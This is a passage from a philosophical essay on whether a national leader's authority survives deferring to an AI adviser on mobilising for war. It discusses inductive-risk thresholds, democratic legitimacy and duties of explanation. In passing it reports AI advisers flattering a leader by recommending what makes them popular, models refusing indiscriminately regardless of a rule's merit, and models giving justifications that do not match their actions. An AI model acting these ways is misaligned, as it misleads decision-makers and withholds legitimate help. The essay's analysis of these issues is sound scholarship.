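The leader should therefore respond to the team's alarm first with further checks and reversible preparations. The leader can have wide discretion to order these, because a mistake in doing so usually does little harm. The leader should reject the adviser's conclusion outright only on evidence much closer to a broken leg, confirmed by someone other than the neighbour and, if there is time, by someone who doesn't know which answer the leader hopes to hear.

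## Which questions should a leader not leave to the adviser?

A leader who overrides the adviser because of evidence like a broken leg thinks the adviser has made a mistake. Raz's independence condition gives a different reason not to follow it. On some matters, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, so even an adviser that never made mistakes should not decide them. Alf's friendships are such a matter because they are his own, but a bad decision about war would kill other people.

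### Deciding in the public's name

If the independence condition protects the leader's decision, citizens must lose something when the best judge decides instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Anna Stilz thinks people have an interest in living under institutions that in some way reflect their own judgements and priorities. Otherwise, she argues, large parts of their lives can come to seem hostile and beyond their grasp. *Public Conception of Political Authority* counts God's rule over the Israelites in the Bible as tyranny because the rules were made for them but not in their name. Officials act in citizens' name when they represent them, so that citizens can regard the decisions as their own.

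On either view, something would be missing if a machine chose war for a country, even if it chose correctly. But this gives the leader no reason to count tanks personally, because the count needs to be accurate, not to reflect citizens' priorities. Placani describes a yacht club whose board bans inflatable toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys loses nothing by leaving the matter to the board, but the independence condition might not be met for a member for whom the choice was an important exercise of autonomy. Similarly, most people care a great deal about whether a ministry sends their children to fight, but little about how it interprets satellite images.

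The leader should therefore apply the condition to each part of the decision separately. The adviser may well be the better judge of facts, such as whether field hospitals have moved forward, and of probabilities, such as how likely an attack is if the reserves mobilise and how likely if they stay at home. But the leader must also decide how likely an attack has to be before mobilising is worth the risk, and this depends on questions of value, such as how much the lives of the neighbour's civilians count. The case for leaving questions of value to a representative of the public is much stronger.

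The division is not exact. Before anyone can estimate the chance of an attack, somebody has to decide whether 50 soldiers seizing a customs post would count as one. If the leader would go to war over the customs post but the adviser is forecasting only full invasions, an accurate forecast could still mislead the leader.

One could object that Stilz's argument protects the public's priorities, not the leader's, and a leader elected to cut taxes may have unusual views about war. This is a good reason for the leader to consult parliament, and perhaps to ask the adviser what surveys show. But somebody has to decide tonight, and the public may be divided or may never have considered how much risk to accept for a border town.

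### When is the evidence sufficient?

An adviser that says only "mobilise" has answered all of these questions at once. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that even scientists can't avoid value judgements. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

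For the leader, the point can be put as a formula. Let c be the harm done by mobilising needlessly, and d the extra harm done if an attack finds the country unprepared. If mobilising doesn't change the chance of an attack, the leader should mobilise when that chance is above

c / (c + d).

| Harm of being caught unprepared, compared with mobilising needlessly | Mobilise if the chance of attack is above |
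|---|---|
| One-sixth as bad | 86% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Four times as bad | 20% |
| Nineteen times as bad | 5% |

If two advisers both put the chance of an attack at 30 per cent, one may recommend mobilising because it treats being caught unprepared as four times as bad as mobilising needlessly, while the other recommends waiting because it treats the two harms as equal. A leader who heard only the recommendations would think the advisers disagreed about how likely the neighbour was to attack. The leader can uncover the difference by asking each adviser what chance of an attack would change its recommendation.

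The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected to Rudner that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses, without accepting or rejecting any, and let other people decide what to do. Isaac Levi objected that only decisions about how to act require value judgements, and that Rudner had confused these with decisions about what to believe. Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's defenders have not refuted either objection.

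Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, replies that scientists take such risks long before they state a conclusion. Her examples are laboratory studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in animals. For a given experiment, a stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms about harmless chemicals but misses more harmful ones. Researchers also have to decide how to treat doubtful data. Officials who see only the final result can't weigh the consequences of these choices, because they don't know that anyone made them.

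The adviser's forecast involves similar choices. A satellite image may show vehicles that could be either field hospitals or supply trucks. If the developer has set the system to label vehicles as hospitals whenever it is at least 60 per cent sure, it will miss few real hospitals but will sometimes mistake trucks for them. Jeffrey would recommend that the system carry the probabilities into its forecast instead of choosing a label, which would avoid this particular judgement. But somebody would still have chosen which roads the satellites should photograph.

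Practical limits on how advisers report can also reintroduce value judgements. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly by considering how they have to communicate results. If the leader's briefing allows only "low", "medium" or "high", an adviser whose estimate of the chance of attack falls between two of these has to choose which way to round, and rounding one way may be much more dangerous than rounding the other.

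Rudner is clearly right about "mobilise". For forecasts, Jeffrey's proposal removes most of the problem, and the leader can often find out whether the rest matters. Suppose the chance of an attack is 90 per cent if the vehicles are hospitals and 60 per cent if they are trucks. A leader who would mobilise at 20 per cent or more can ignore the doubt about the vehicles, but one who would mobilise only at 85 per cent or more needs to resolve it.

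A leader still may not treat wishes as evidence. Douglas distinguishes between direct and indirect roles for values. The horror of war can play an indirect role by affecting how sure the leader needs to be, but it can't play a direct role as a reason to think that an attack is unlikely.

In *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025) respond to arguments like Rudner's by saying that thresholds based on social values can be called arbitrary just as purely scientific ones can. They have a point, since nobody can prove that being caught unprepared is four times as bad as mobilising needlessly, rather than three or five. But some threshold is unavoidable, and if the leader doesn't choose one, the adviser's recommendation will depend on one that came from its training.

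### Taking moral conclusions on trust

If an adviser is also better than the leader at moral questions, the leader would seem to have the same reason to defer about the threshold as about the tanks. Many philosophers find moral deference troubling. It seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend or an ethics professor said so, though it seems fine to learn from a physicist that there are more than four phases of matter.

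Sarah McGrath is especially interested in "pure" moral deference, where someone already knows the relevant facts and takes only the moral conclusion from another person. Alison Hills objects that people who take a moral conclusion on trust may be right but don't understand why, so they can't explain it or apply it reliably to a new case. For example, a leader who has accepted on trust that mobilising is worth the risk may not know what to do if half the tanks withdraw.

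Critics explain the unease differently. They think deferring to a moral expert would be acceptable, but that it is very hard to tell who the experts are. We can eventually check whether a forecast was right, but not whether a leader gave the right weight to the neighbour's civilians. An example supports the critics. If a leader knows that he has always cared too little about foreigners, and recognises that a colleague is fairer, it would be admirable of him to defer to her about those civilians, even if he never fully came to feel as she does.

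The critics seem right that moral deference is not always wrong, but Hills's point matters more for a head of government than for most people. A private person can accept a single conclusion on trust without going further, but a leader has to make dozens of related decisions as a crisis develops and must explain them to the public.

People often recognise a good moral adviser by character. According to Media Evolution's *On AI moral advisors for sustainability*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks moral authority requires wisdom, compassion and trustworthiness, and belongs to people who can "stand behind their words". He thinks we judge this partly from faces, gestures and tone of voice, which a text system lacks. A general who has buried his own soldiers may speak about casualties with this authority. But faces and voices are poor evidence by themselves, since politicians practise using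 them. Tests of moral reasoning might provide better evidence.

### Tests of AI systems as moral advisers

AI systems do well on some of these tests. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar says he thinks the best models are probably better at moral reasoning than the typical person. He reviews a benchmark in which philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for 1,000 cases. The best models scored only about 60 to 70 per cent analysing the cases, but nobody had measured how well people would do. Lazar and Menghang Zhu therefore asked models to write marking criteria, as the philosophers had done, and their scores rose as high as 89 per cent. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), which reports this work, concludes that models have substantial moral knowledge.

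These were written cases, however, and Lazar points out that whoever reduces a real situation to under 500 words has already identified most of what matters morally. He also chooses to score models on whether their responses are well reasoned and within the range that people in a liberal democracy could accept, not on whether they match a right answer. An adviser could get full marks by treating surprise attack as four times as bad as needless mobilisation, or by treating them as equally bad, provided it argued well. A high score therefore doesn't show which threshold the leader should adopt.

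A system's good arguments may also have little to do with what it recommends. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas. Nearly all used the language of advanced moral reasoning, but some gave justifications that did not match the actions they chose. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes a related worry that Haas and colleagues call the "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without having stable commitments. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Haas and colleagues also warn that a model may answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. A leader could then get different views of acceptable risk on different days.

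Lazar's group tested the stability of models' preferences by asking them which of two statements they preferred. The researchers wrote each of 100 statements in seven versions, from weakest to strongest, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model with coherent values should choose a statement more often as it gets stronger. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, while one that had not been through the later stages of training scored 10 per cent. Lazar doesn't claim that these preferences predict what a model would do in practice, but the scores are low for an adviser that would weigh lives against territory.

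How people respond to moral advice is also a concern. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments in Britain with everyday dilemmas, such as whether to sell a laptop to an uncle for the agreed $200 after someone online offers $300. In the first, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. The advice influenced them about equally whether they thought it came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher, although they rated the philosopher as more trustworthy.

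In the second experiment, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice on other matters. For half of them, the chatbot was designed to give useless answers. It told one person who asked about lazy teammates to try daily interpretive dance. These people noticed and rated the chatbot badly, yet its later moral advice influenced them about as much as it influenced those who had received good answers. The third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for selling to the stranger. Good reasons were no more persuasive than a recommendation followed only by a restatement of the dilemma. Absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, made people less inclined to sell to him.

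Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to moral advice that seems good enough. Some participants may instead have thought of good reasons themselves when they read the bare recommendation. The stakes were also tiny, and the experiments did not measure whether the advice improved anyone's judgement. But the results suggest that printing the adviser's reasons under its recommendation isn't enough. A leader who wants to judge those reasons should write down how much risk is acceptable before reading them.

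### Whose reasons does the advice follow?

Raz's dependence thesis, that directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the people they address, is also a useful test of advice. But it is difficult to apply to a leader, who has reasons both as an office-holder and as a politician. Suppose a crisis would help the leader win an election in three weeks. Advice to mobilise for that reason would serve the leader's political interests, but the leader makes the decision as an office-holder, and the office exists to protect the public.

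An AI adviser may learn to recommend whatever makes the leader popular, even if nobody asks it to. This could happen if the leader's staff rate its answers and the developer trains it on those ratings. The adviser would then be less like Raz's arbitrator than like an arbitrator who hopes one of the parties will hire him again.

Placani notes that, for Raz, an authority can consider other interests, such as the needs of its own bureaucracy, provided that it acts primarily on its subjects' reasons. An AI adviser can therefore consider how many call-up notices the ministry can send in a night, but it should not recommend delaying mobilisation to spare embarrassment to the minister who bought the system.

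The developer's aims can affect advice too. Lazar's group asked models to help people get around rules, some sound and others unjust, illegitimate or absurd. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate for every kind of rule. Grok also made little distinction but tended to help. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the rules better. Lazar attributes the indiscriminate refusals to training rather than a lack of ability. An adviser trained this way might be reluctant to discuss breaking an old agreement on troop numbers that the neighbour has already broken.

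A developer can also introduce a bias without meaning to. Payne's simulated leaders never used any of the eight concessions available to them, and there is no sign that anyone designed them that way. A leader is less likely to notice a missing option than a bad recommendation, so officials should list the options themselves before seeing the adviser's list.

Matching the adviser to human values in general would not be enough, because a system could match worldwide surveys closely and still misjudge how much risk this country's public would accept. *Position* (2026), a review of how researchers evaluate AI moral reasoning, reports that existing benchmarks mostly test whether models reproduce the distribution of human values and rarely test whether they apply moral principles correctly.

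### What the leader should specify and check

Before a crisis, the leader should define what counts as an attack, decide whose deaths and losses matter and how much, and rule out any options that are unacceptable whatever the forecast. The adviser should then estimate the chance of an attack under each remaining option and list the assumptions that most affect each estimate. If the adviser also recommends an option, it should use the leader's weights and state the probability of attack at which its recommendation would change.

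Few leaders could say offhand how many times worse a surprise attack is than a needless mobilisation. The adviser can help by working out the consequences of an answer. It might calculate that a threshold of 20 per cent would have meant mobilising before six of the neighbour's last ten exercises. If that seems excessive, the leader can reconsider the weights. Settling the weights with the cabinet in advance would make it harder for the leader to adjust them on the night to suit a decision already made. The cabinet should keep the threshold secret, or the neighbour could try to hold its preparations just below it.

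Officials can check whether the adviser follows these instructions by changing one detail in a file and running it again. The recommendation shouldn't change if they move the election date or state which answer the leader hopes for. Because AI systems can give different answers to the same question, officials also need to run unchanged files twice. If moving the election date changes the recommendation in 12 files out of 100, and rerunning the unchanged files changes it in three, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The test works only if the adviser can't tell these files from real ones.

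Other details should sometimes change the recommendation. If the leader has said that the neighbour's civilians count, officials can double the number listed in a file as living near the fighting. In many files the recommendation will rightly stay the same, because the chance of an attack is far above or below the threshold. But if doubling the number never changes a recommendation, even in close cases, the adviser is probably not giving those civilians the weight that the leader chose.

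## Are better decisions enough to make a leader's rule legitimate?

Suppose the adviser passes these checks, forecasts better than the leader, and warns of an attack. The leader calls up the reserves on its advice. On the service conception, good advice strengthens the leader's authority, because reservists who obey are more likely to do what they have reason to do. But suppose one of them asks why she has to leave her job and go to the border, and the leader says only, "The system advised it." She may feel the leader owes her more than this, even if the advice was right. Several critics of Raz would agree with her, because they think a government's legitimacy also depends on how it reaches its decisions and who makes them.

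### Procedure as well as results

Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the normal justification condition concerns an authority's directives, not how it arrived at them. This works for doctors, since a patient has no reason to care whether her doctor read the research or asked an expert, as long as the treatment is right. But people often object when a government makes good decisions in secret. Hershovitz thinks they have reason to, and not only because open debate may produce better decisions. He concludes that "making decisions together can be more important than getting them right", because a government that hides important decisions fails to respect citizens as people who take part in governing themselves.

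Hershovitz also thinks that Raz describes government as one group giving orders to another, whereas citizens of a well-run democracy bind themselves. The members of a football team do this when they decide together which tournament to enter. The comparison is less convincing for people who voted against the leader, and he leaves open how far a collective decision binds those who opposed it.

He accepts that a fair procedure might lose its value if it kept producing disasters. He also points out that voters elect representatives partly to study questions that voters have no time to study themselves. This supports the leader's case, since consulting a good adviser is one way of studying a question. Raz accepted that taking part in politics is valuable enough to justify somewhat worse decisions, so the two disagree partly about how much worse those decisions can be.

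Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz can't distinguish a sound decision reached democratically from an identical one reached undemocratically. If officials replaced elections with very accurate anonymous polls and made equally good laws, those laws would have the same authority on Raz's view. Raz also described legitimate authorities as more likely to lead to sound action than any other way of deciding. Rondel infers that, on this view, people could justifiably abolish a democracy as soon as more competent rulers became available. On the same view, if the AI adviser makes better decisions than the leader, people may already be justified in abolishing their democracy.

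Rondel thinks fairness explains why democracies keep some authority even when they decide badly. The many people who have never voted for a winning candidate must believe that elections keep choosing the wrong government, yet they can still accept the results as binding because everyone had an equal vote. But fairness can't be the whole explanation, because deciding whether to mobilise by tossing a coin would also treat all citizens equally, and that would be ludicrous.

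As Rost explains, Christiano bases democratic authority on "public equality", which requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Suppose the leader calls up many reservists from the poor north of the country and few from the capital. There may be a good reason, such as the northern units living closest to the border. But if the leader says only "the system advised it", families in the north can't tell whether the government considered their lives as important as anyone else's. On Christiano's view, the government has failed them even if it did consider their lives equally important. If the adviser's abilities far exceeded theirs, the families could find it even harder to judge whether it had.

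### Can results explain why procedure matters?

Raz thought his account could accommodate elections. In a 2006 passage that Rondel quotes, he wrote that if people have a duty to obey whoever the majority elects, this just shows that elected governments satisfy the service conception. He added that expressing people's standing as free and autonomous agents may give some democratic governments limited authority.

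Hershovitz had already rejected a defence of this kind. If the value of a fair procedure counts among the reasons that an authority helps people follow, then any correct theory of legitimacy would agree with the normal justification condition, and the condition would be uninformative. On his reading, whether a rule about prescription drugs meets the condition depends on whether it leads people to make better decisions about drugs, not on whether they decide in the way they should. Raz treated the value of choosing one's own friends as an exception, which would have been unnecessary if the condition already covered it. Hershovitz seems right about the normal justification condition, but the independence condition could still accommodate some of the value of procedure if it protects what a people decides together as well as what one person decides alone.

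A simpler reply, which philosophers call instrumentalist, is that procedures matter because of the results they produce. Voters can remove a leader who governs badly, and public debate exposes mistakes before they become disasters. Rondel himself repeats the political scientist Robert Dahl's claims that democracy helps prevent cruel autocrats from governing and helps people protect their own interests. On this view, "the system advised it" is a bad answer because it leaves the decision unexplained, so nobody can find the mistakes in it.

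This reply accounts for much of what worries Hershovitz and Rondel. Rulers who don't have to face voters may govern well for a time, but it would be rash to count on that lasting. The two sides disagree in rarer cases. Suppose the neighbour withdraws, the reservists return home safely, and explaining the decision would not improve any later one. An instrumentalist would see no reason for the leader to explain it, but Hershovitz would, because the leader interrupted the reservists' lives while acting in their name. His answer seems better, though in most crises an instrumentalist would give the leader the same instructions.

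### Experts and bosses

In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do. But he denies that these people therefore have authority over the rest of us, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls this inference from expertise to authority, which makes rule by experts look attractive, the "expert/boss fallacy".

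Concluding that an expert should be boss requires a further premise connecting knowledge to the right to rule. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund considers giving economists extra votes. He objects that some reasonable citizens could doubt that economists or university graduates would decide better. He thinks this is enough to make it wrong to expect everyone to accept the economists' expertise as a justification for their power. He allows that moral or political expertise could justify authority if the claim to it were generally acceptable, even if it did not persuade everyone.

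In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan says that "because I know best", if true, is a much better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that a test of general acceptability comes close to assuming that democracy is right. Caplan has a point about numbers, since a large group can be as wrong as a small one. But people who lose a vote had the same say as the winners and may win the next one. If economists had extra votes, everyone else would have less say in every election, and might reasonably object even if the economists were right about trade.

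Other philosophers doubt that expertise could give anyone general political authority. According to *Authority and Expertise*, citizens with different values may have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts, or may have reason to obey different ones. A pacifist and a retired general, for example, might have good grounds to trust different AI systems. *Political Authority and Expertise* argues that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. A government can check an AI adviser's forecasts of troop movements against what happens, but no system has a proven record of deciding how much risk to accept to protect a border town.

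The leader, unlike the adviser, has a good answer to Estlund's question. In *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Estlund explains that he did not mean the question rhetorically, because some bosses are legitimate. An elected leader can tell the reservist that she and her fellow citizens chose who would make this decision. A leader who says "the system advised it" appeals instead to the adviser's expertise, which on Estlund's view can't justify the order by itself.

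The difference matters most for people who, like Raz's pharmacologist, know more than the government does. If the leader's authority rested only on knowing better, it would not cover a reservist who used to run the army's intelligence service. Viehoff's *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* calls such cases "authority gaps" and suggests that democracies may have fewer of them, if a law's democratic origin can itself create a duty to obey. Raz could reply that the reservist should still report because an army has to act together. That is probably reason enough for her to obey tonight's call-up, but it doesn't explain why she should accept the leader's judgement that the country needs to mobilise.

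### What power is for, who uses it, and how

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks what power is used for, how people use it, and who uses it. The quality of decisions bears only on the first question. To use power in the right way, officials must stay within limits, apply known rules consistently, and answer to people who can challenge and replace them. The right people to govern are those the political community has democratically authorised. Lazar uses "legitimacy" for the way people exercise power and "authority" for their right to exercise it, so his terms are narrower than Raz's.

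An example from *Automatic Authorities* shows why the question of who should decide is separate from whether the decision is good. During the Covid pandemic, governments wanted phone apps that would warn people who had been near someone with the virus. The apps worked properly only with a Bluetooth protocol that Google and Apple controlled. The companies chose a version that protected privacy but could not help health officials trace contacts themselves. Lazar sets aside whether this was the right balance and argues that public health authorities should have struck it. He could say the same of a developer who trains an AI adviser and so determines how much weight it gives to civilians' lives.

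Lazar then argues that neither legitimacy nor authority is possible in complete secrecy. He imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 constables to punish littering. A computer chooses them at random and tells only them, and the town keeps no record. When a constable orders someone to pick up litter, she can't show that she has the right to do so. Lazar thinks the town has tried to give her authority and failed. Secret limits on power have a similar weakness, since people can't hold an official to a rule unless they can find out whether the official broke it.

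He concludes that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to determine whether those in power are governing legitimately and with proper authority. He calls this the publicity requirement. To meet it, officials must be able to explain their decisions. They owe explanations to the whole political community, including people a decision doesn't affect. They don't have to explain every decision to everyone, but an explanation must be available if citizens ask for one.

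Lazar also connects explanation with self-government. Someone who makes every decision by horoscope, and happens to do well, has less control over his life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Similarly, a community has less control over how it is governed when it doesn't know why its leaders act. Relying on an adviser with an excellent record isn't luck, which makes the comparison seem unfair, but a public that hears only "the system advised it" has no way to know that the adviser is good.

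### What the leader would have to explain

Lazar wants to know which rules and evidence officials used, whether a small change in the data would have changed the result, which people were responsible, and who authorised them. He doesn't ask for a technical account of how an AI model works, which even its developers may be unable to give. The leader could meet most of these demands by saying that the adviser put the chance of an attack at 90 per cent, that independent auditors had checked its record, and that the cabinet had agreed beforehand to mobilise above 20 per cent. The leader should also say whether any minister disagreed. Because the threshold was so low, the leader could add that the order would have been the same whether some vehicles were field hospitals or trucks.

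Such details can reveal mistakes that aren't apparent from the result alone. In the Australian scandal known as Robodebt, an automated system sent thousands of people notices to repay benefits. According to Lazar, a lawsuit revealed that the system had averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. Someone who knew only that the system had calculated the debt could not have identified this error.

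An explanation also has to describe how the leader reached the decision. Lazar distinguishes it from a justification, which shows that an act was permissible without showing how it came about. An AI adviser could write an excellent justification for almost any order within seconds. If the leader mobilised because the adviser recommended it, and then gave a speech about the neighbour's long history of aggression, the public would hear reasons that played no part in the decision.

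Some object that this is too much to ask, because people often invent reasons for their decisions afterwards. Lazar replies that officials can say what evidence they had and which procedures they followed without analysing their private motives. Cabinet minutes can show that the leader asked about the trucks, even if nobody knows whether the leader privately wanted a war.

### The objection that accuracy suffices

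Most patients would choose a more effective medicine over one that doctors understand better. If accuracy matters more than explanation when lives are at stake, perhaps the reservist should prefer an excellent adviser whose reasons nobody can follow.

Lazar replies that this argument would excuse any wise dictator. People have good reason to overthrow even a benevolent dictator, because they are not the dictator's equals and do not govern themselves. An instrumentalist will not accept this, but Lazar adds that in practice illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely for long. He also thinks medicine has three features that government often lacks. Researchers can test a drug in controlled trials, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients usually want the same thing. By contrast, if a judge keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts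 another arrest, nobody can find out what that defendant would have done if released.

The border case has some of these features. The government can test the adviser's forecasts, at least on smaller events, but it can't observe what would have happened if the leader had not mobilised. The leader's interests may also differ from the reservists', especially if there is an election in three weeks. And the leader chooses the risk for the reservists, whereas a patient who takes a mysterious medicine chooses it for herself. The medical comparison therefore gives the leader good reason to believe a forecast that nobody can fully explain, if its record is strong enough, but little reason to refuse to explain the order.

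Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that research on automated decisions often neglects this difference. Researchers have asked whether systems that help decide who gets bail, a loan or a university place are fair, accurate or efficient, and whether experts run them. They have often treated the answers as settling whether the systems are legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt think these answers describe how people use power but not why they are entitled to it. Someone can judge better without being entitled to decide, like the financial expert in Darwall's example.

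Other researchers have treated legitimacy as a matter of what the public believes. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that the public can be mistaken, as it was about Volkswagen and Enron before their misconduct became known. People also become less willing to question an institution once it is part of their daily lives. A survey finding that 80 per cent of citizens trusted the leader's adviser would help to predict whether they would obey, but would not show that they ought to.

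### From an AI ruler to an elected leader with an adviser

If the AI system itself could order the reserves to mobilise, nearly all these objections would apply. Voters would not have elected it and could not remove it at the next election. Its expertise would not give it the right to rule, and people who reasonably distrusted it would have no say.

Most of this changes when an elected leader gives the order, because citizens had an equal vote in choosing that leader and can vote them out. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that people may use automated systems to exercise powers they already legitimately have. For example, an insurer that the law allows to set premiums may not need new permission to set them with software. Likewise, the elected leader keeps the power to mobilise whether the forecast comes from a machine or a general.

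But Stone and Mittelstadt do require new authorisation when a system gives power to someone new, or substantially changes how an official uses theirs. They think COMPAS gave its developer influence over pretrial detention that had previously belonged to the state. An AI adviser's developer would gain similar influence if its choices determined how much risk the country accepted, or which options the leader saw. Electing the leader doesn't authorise the developer to have that influence. The objection therefore applies to an AI adviser as well as an AI ruler, and is stronger if the leader has no other source of information.

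Parliament could meet much of it without interpreting satellite images. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that legislatures set the conditions under which insurers may operate but leave individual premiums to the companies. Parliament could similarly authorise the use of an adviser, require independent audits and forbid the developer to choose the threshold for mobilising, while leaving the forecasting to experts. Whether the law requires the leader to make the final decision in person is a separate matter.

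The demand for an explanation also remains. Human advisers have always influenced leaders, but parliament can question an intelligence chief, compare her account with the leader's and press for her dismissal, even though voters don't usually learn everything she said. An AI system can answer questions too, but a person must still be accountable for choosing it and relying on it. Telling the reservist that the system advised the decision doesn't identify that person.

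### Explanations that have to wait

The leader can't always explain at once. The cabinet may need to keep its threshold secret from the neighbour, and details of the forecast might reveal what the country's satellites can see.

Lazar considers this problem for armed forces that use AI. They owe explanations to the people they protect, not to the adversaries their decisions affect, because they act in the name of those they protect and use their resources. He proposes that they explain themselves in a secure setting to democratic representatives whom the public has entrusted with oversight. He thinks the duty is just as strong even though fewer people hear the explanation.

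Suppose a committee of seven members of parliament, some of them from the opposition, receives the forecast, the adviser's record, the threshold and the ministers' objections within a day of the order. The leader should not choose the members, because he or she might pick people who never ask difficult questions. The committee also needs the information early enough to press for a change of course. If it first learns about the forecast after the war has started, it can still blame the leader, but it is too late to stop people being sent to fight.

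The public should eventually hear the explanation as well. A leader who decides when it is safe to publish may delay until just after the next election. Parliament could fix a date in advance and let the committee, not the leader, postpone it. Officials should also write the record on the night of the decision, before anyone knows whether the neighbour will attack, because a leader who writes it a year later may honestly misremember whether they had doubts.

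A private explanation only partly meets Christiano's demand. Until the record is public, families in the north have to take the committee's word that the government treated them as equals. Lazar accepts that legitimacy comes in degrees, so a private explanation can be better than none and still worse than a public one. The leader should keep private only what secrecy requires. On the first night, the leader can say, without helping the neighbour, that the decision was the leader's own, what the mobilisation is meant to achieve, who has seen the evidence, and when the public will see it.

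## Does a leader who defers give up authority or exercise it?

When the committee asks why the reserves went to the border, the leader can say that the adviser's forecast of an attack was above the cabinet's threshold. A member may then ask what the leader contributed, since the leader signed the order but the adviser reached the conclusion. People who agree that the order was right can still disagree about whether the leader used the authority of the office or handed it to the adviser.

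### The argument for exercise

The service conception gives the leader a good answer, which runs in four steps.

1. A leader has authority over citizens if they act better on the reasons they already have by following the leader's orders than by judging for themselves.
2. A leader who follows a more reliable adviser gives orders that fit those reasons more often.
3. Citizens therefore gain more from obeying a leader who defers than from obeying one who insists on judging alone.
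4. So deferring strengthens the leader's authority.

Suppose the reservist who used to run the army's intelligence service is right about 80 per cent of questions like this one. She would do better to trust herself than a leader who judges alone and is right 70 per cent of the time, but she would do better to trust the leader if he or she follows the adviser and is right 90 per cent of the time. Leaving aside the need for an army to act together, the leader has then gained authority over her by deferring.

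The second step has some support from people who study war. Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018), in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*, thought that machine learning could make decisions about using force more accurate, but warned that it could harm the states that relied on it. As in the reply to Wolff, a leader who decides whom to follow is still using judgement, just as a finance minister who accepts the statisticians' inflation figure is still running the ministry.

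Critics such as Hershovitz would reject the fourth step because they think legitimacy depends on more than results. But the argument has a problem even for people who accept Raz's theory, because the improvement in the second step comes entirely from the adviser.

### Does the leader only pass the advice on?

If the leader adds nothing to the adviser's output, the reservists could read the adviser's warnings on a public website and be right just as often. The leader would be like a newsreader who reads out a storm warning. People who take shelter are following the forecasters, and nobody thinks the newsreader is an authority on the weather or has authority over them.

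Defenders of the leader reply that a warning on a website would not bring thousands of reservists to the right barracks on the same night, whereas the leader's order does, because soldiers and officials recognise the office. This is true, but it is weak evidence that the leader is exercising authority. No British bill becomes law without royal assent, yet no monarch has refused it since 1708, when Queen Anne, on her ministers' advice, rejected a bill to arm a Scottish militia. Her successors have kept a legal power that other people in effect exercise. A leader who signed everything the adviser recommended would be in much the same position.

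The leader may also contribute by choosing the question. Asking whether the neighbour will attack this week produces a forecast, while asking what would persuade the neighbour to withdraw may lead to negotiations. The adviser's accuracy doesn't determine which question the leader should ask. But a system that watches the border continuously may send a warning before the leader has asked anything, in which case the leader hasn't chosen the question.

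A better reply is that the leader still applies their own values. Leaders with different thresholds for mobilising can give opposite orders on the same forecast, so the forecast alone doesn't determine the order. Even when the forecast is high enough for all of them to mobilise, each has applied a view about how much risk to accept. The reply fails if the adviser also proposed the threshold and the leader adopted it without considering what it meant.

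Leaders can take responsibility for an outcome without having decided anything, so their responsibility alone doesn't show that they exercised authority. A justice minister may resign after a prison escape that she could not have prevented, and people may be right to expect this of her. A leader who contributed only a willingness to take the blame would be a scapegoat. When responsibility affects what the leader does beforehand, for instance by making her check the warning, it supports the view that deferring is an exercise of authority.

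The pass-through objection therefore succeeds against the argument as a general claim. Better results don't show that a leader is exercising authority, because a leader who only signs whatever the adviser recommends would get the same results. But a leader who sets the threshold, chooses what to ask and can replace the adviser is doing much more than passing on the adviser's decisions.

### Danaher on rule by algorithm

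The legal philosopher John Danaher thinks people can lose control of government even while its decisions improve. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. People may remain formally in charge but have less and less to do.

He argues that a legitimate procedure must allow people to take part in it and understand it. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces both, so it threatens legitimacy. He models this argument on Estlund's worry about rule by experts, but thinks the problem may be worse with algorithms because experts can sometimes explain themselves.

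His example is Amazon's warehouses. People used to arrange warehouses by category, so anyone could learn where the books were. Amazon introduced a program that assigns each item to whatever shelf has room. This wastes less space, and the workers understand its purpose, but they cannot find anything without the program's directions. A government's intelligence service could change in the same way. If officials began to file their reports in a form suited to the adviser, and nobody kept up the old maps and regional files, a leader who wanted a human opinion might find no one able to give one.

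Danaher does not conclude that governments should reject such systems. He thinks both results and procedures matter, so a gain in one can compensate for a loss in the other. An algorithm may find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, or treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do.

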